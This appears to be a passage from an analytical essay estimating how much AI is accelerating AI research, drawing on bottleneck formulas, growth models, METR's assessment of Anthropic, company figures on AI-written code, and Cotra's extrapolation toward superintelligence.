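1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

In a 100-day project, if AI does 20 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast, those 20 days shrink to about five hours. The other 80 days remain, so the project goes only 1.25 times as fast. If AI does 80 days' worth at that speed, the project goes 4.8 times as fast.

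| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Until AI does nearly all of the work of developing AI, increasing its share speeds up development more than making it faster at the tasks it already does.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which isn't quite right. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports one Anthropic researcher's account that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Faster coding can therefore help more than the formula suggests, but the extra experiments also need chips, which faster coding doesn't supply.

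### Ideas that get harder to find

Let A stand for how good AI is. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. A standard economic model of research says that

improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is research effort, λ is the returns to that effort, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If L stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. So far, AI companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

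Now suppose that AI does the research, and that L therefore grows in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up only if λ exceeds β. The table shows how many months each doubling of A would take if the first took 12.

| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

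In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into the first 41 months. No real process could follow that curve forever, but even the first few doublings would be dramatic. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all its own research, so full automation is not enough to produce Good's intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ ÷ β from past growth. When progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They take both A and the inputs to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, on the border between the top and bottom rows.

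### Why computing matters so much

That ratio includes experiments as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If labour and experimental computing matter equally and AI multiplies only the labour, the exponent becomes λ/2 − β, which is well below zero when λ equals β.

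How much a chip shortage would slow research depends on whether clever researchers can make up for it, for instance by running fewer but better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Training may also need more chips, because some better methods help only in large models.

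The paper turns all this into a test that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index:

1. Tripling the efficiency of AI's algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score.
2. With a ratio of 1, research effort also has to triple each time efficiency triples, or progress slows down.
3. So for progress to sustain itself, 7 extra points must make research effort at least three times as large. This works out at about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

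For comparison, Anthropic's engineers estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's best models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, a 7-point gain raises research effort only 1.9-fold, which is too little to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would lower the 9%. But they also think each point has recently started to add more to productivity, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

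The speed-up could also be temporary. If a piece of code uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. AI is good at this kind of improvement because a program can time the result, but it can also exhaust the possible gains quickly. Many people have observed that AI is taking only the low-hanging fruit. In response, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps to pick apples.

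AI needs only the skills used in AI research to speed up its own development, not general capability. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked work, such as mathematics and code, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Outsiders could say little about how strong the loop was until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.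 METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual data requests.

The assessment asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change AI had caused.

#### How much faster

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Since then, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

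That interval understates METR's uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The theorem counts have a similar problem, since steady progress can look like a surge when many problems are about equally difficult.

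When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the doubling comes from a baseline that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope is more likely to continue than a jump is to recur.

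Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR describes the speedup differently, saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

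All of this concerns well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a program or a language model can grade. METR gave this as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration, since progress on messier work may not have sped up at all. A doubling on well-specified tasks is therefore compatible with the weak research judgement that outside tests found. But these tasks make up a good part of AI research, so the doubling could still speed up AI development.

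#### How much of it comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore have sped up the work by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 and the same 80%, that factor would be about 1.3. Either would be a large effect for a technology that barely helped with research two years earlier.

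The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it wasn't AI.

So far AI has mostly helped people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but researchers described early signs that this might change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the worry about chips, at least for a company whose chip supply is growing quickly.

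#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to take METR's word for much of the case that AI caused it.

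METR's word deserves some weight because it kept control of its conclusions, one of which embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "about two" would have been a more informative description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

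METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future because of its criticism of redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

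### What the companies report about themselves

Companies more often publish how much code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing showing that daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level by the third quarter.

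Neither number is close to METR's factor of two, and the bottleneck formula helps explain why. If writing code were a third of the work (an invented share) and AI did it 45 times as fast, research would speed up only 1.5-fold. Writing more lines also doesn't necessarily produce more useful code. But Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher could do.

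*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes two common readings of AI's growing role in research. Some observers see a step towards full automation, and others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Figures on AI's role in coding fit both readings, because programmers have handed routine work to software for decades.

More direct evidence comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and it doesn't measure how well Claude did the work. In another internal comparison, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, while models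 from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

A more concrete result comes from a recurring internal test at Anthropic, in which each new model tries to make the same kind of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The gain is impressive, but this type of improvement is also the most likely to reach a limit. The article notes that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which came out days after the company filed to sell shares.

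#### A different account from Google

Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google DeepMind attributed an above-trend score by its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing and organisational investment.

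The next month, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term loosely means AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements could be true. In the growth model, progress slows unless research effort keeps rising, so AI's help may be keeping a company on its old trend. A steady index can't rule that out, but it is evidence against a doubling at Google, and it fits METR's lower figure for all developers. The companies may also differ in how much they use AI for research, or in what their indexes measure.

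### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published, Ajeya Cotra, who works there but had not joined the project or seen the redacted evidence, argued that the doubling was a bigger deal than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it to the help that researchers must be getting:

1. AI progress comes from better methods and from more training computing. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If each used to contribute half, for example, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
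2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, and progress depends on the square root of each, labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months it takes even more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra guesses about 10 times.

Cotra says this is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, and stresses that it is different from giving each researcher nine assistants. Anthropic's staff gave a similar average in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

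If better AI further speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner, the gains compound. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

The second step is the least secure, because two different assumptions lead to opposite forecasts from the same measured doubling. Under Cotra's square-root rule, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments, so a tenfold labour speed-up can grow to a hundredfold and keep raising the pace. Under the bottleneck formula, if experiments are half the work, even infinitely fast researchers only double the pace, so a company that has already doubled its pace may be near the limit.

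There was also disagreement about how well people can judge their own speed. Read literally, the spring survey implies that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Before METR's assessment, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described this as very unlikely. By that standard, a 12-fold gain six months later is even harder to believe.

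Even if we accept the surveys, they don't imply a runaway loop. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's best scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so the tripling from 4 to 12 took about 14 points, or roughly 8% per point. That is well below the 15% threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which a company below the threshold that keeps adding people and chips can settle at a faster, steady pace. This is a rough check at best, because the surveys asked about individual work and probably aren't comparable.

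Mowshowitz mostly accepted the extrapolation, and only others' surprise at it surprised him. He pointed out that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also cited Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. He listed ways the forecasts could fail, including errors in the estimates, bottlenecks, and a decision by governments or companies to stop.

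The cost of running AI is one such bottleneck. dprkay read an OpenAI graph as showing that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most each used at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks before. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes hard to sustain, though cheaper models would postpone this limit.

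I don't think the evidence supports a forecast as short as a year. One year of faster progress, measured mostly at one company, is enough to estimate the present pace only roughly, and it is very weak evidence about whether the pace will keep rising. But it makes such a forecast more plausible than it was in 2025, when nobody had measured any acceleration they could attribute mainly to AI.

### How much the theorems add

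METR measures how fast a company's models improve and tries to identify the cause, so its assessment is directly relevant to self-improvement. A count of proved theorems does not show how fast models are improving or why. Human researchers with ordinary tools could have built the models that proved the theorems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a burst of theorems had probability 0.8 if AI is substantially speeding up its own development and 0.7 if it isn't. Someone who started at even odds would then put the probability of a substantial speedup at only 53%. Suppose also that METR's finding had probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, allowing for the redactions and the doubtful baseline. Starting again from even odds, that finding alone would raise the probability to 77%. The theorems would then add even less, because the kinds of benchmark behind the finding already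 test mathematics and code.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what share of their technical advances comes from AI and how they divide their computing between experiments, training and AI researchers. This information would do much more to resolve the remaining uncertainty than additional theorems, which would not settle it. The researchers also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, which could show whether more labour can replace chips. This experiment would be expensive, but it would test the assumption on which Cotra's forecast and the bottleneck argument differ most.
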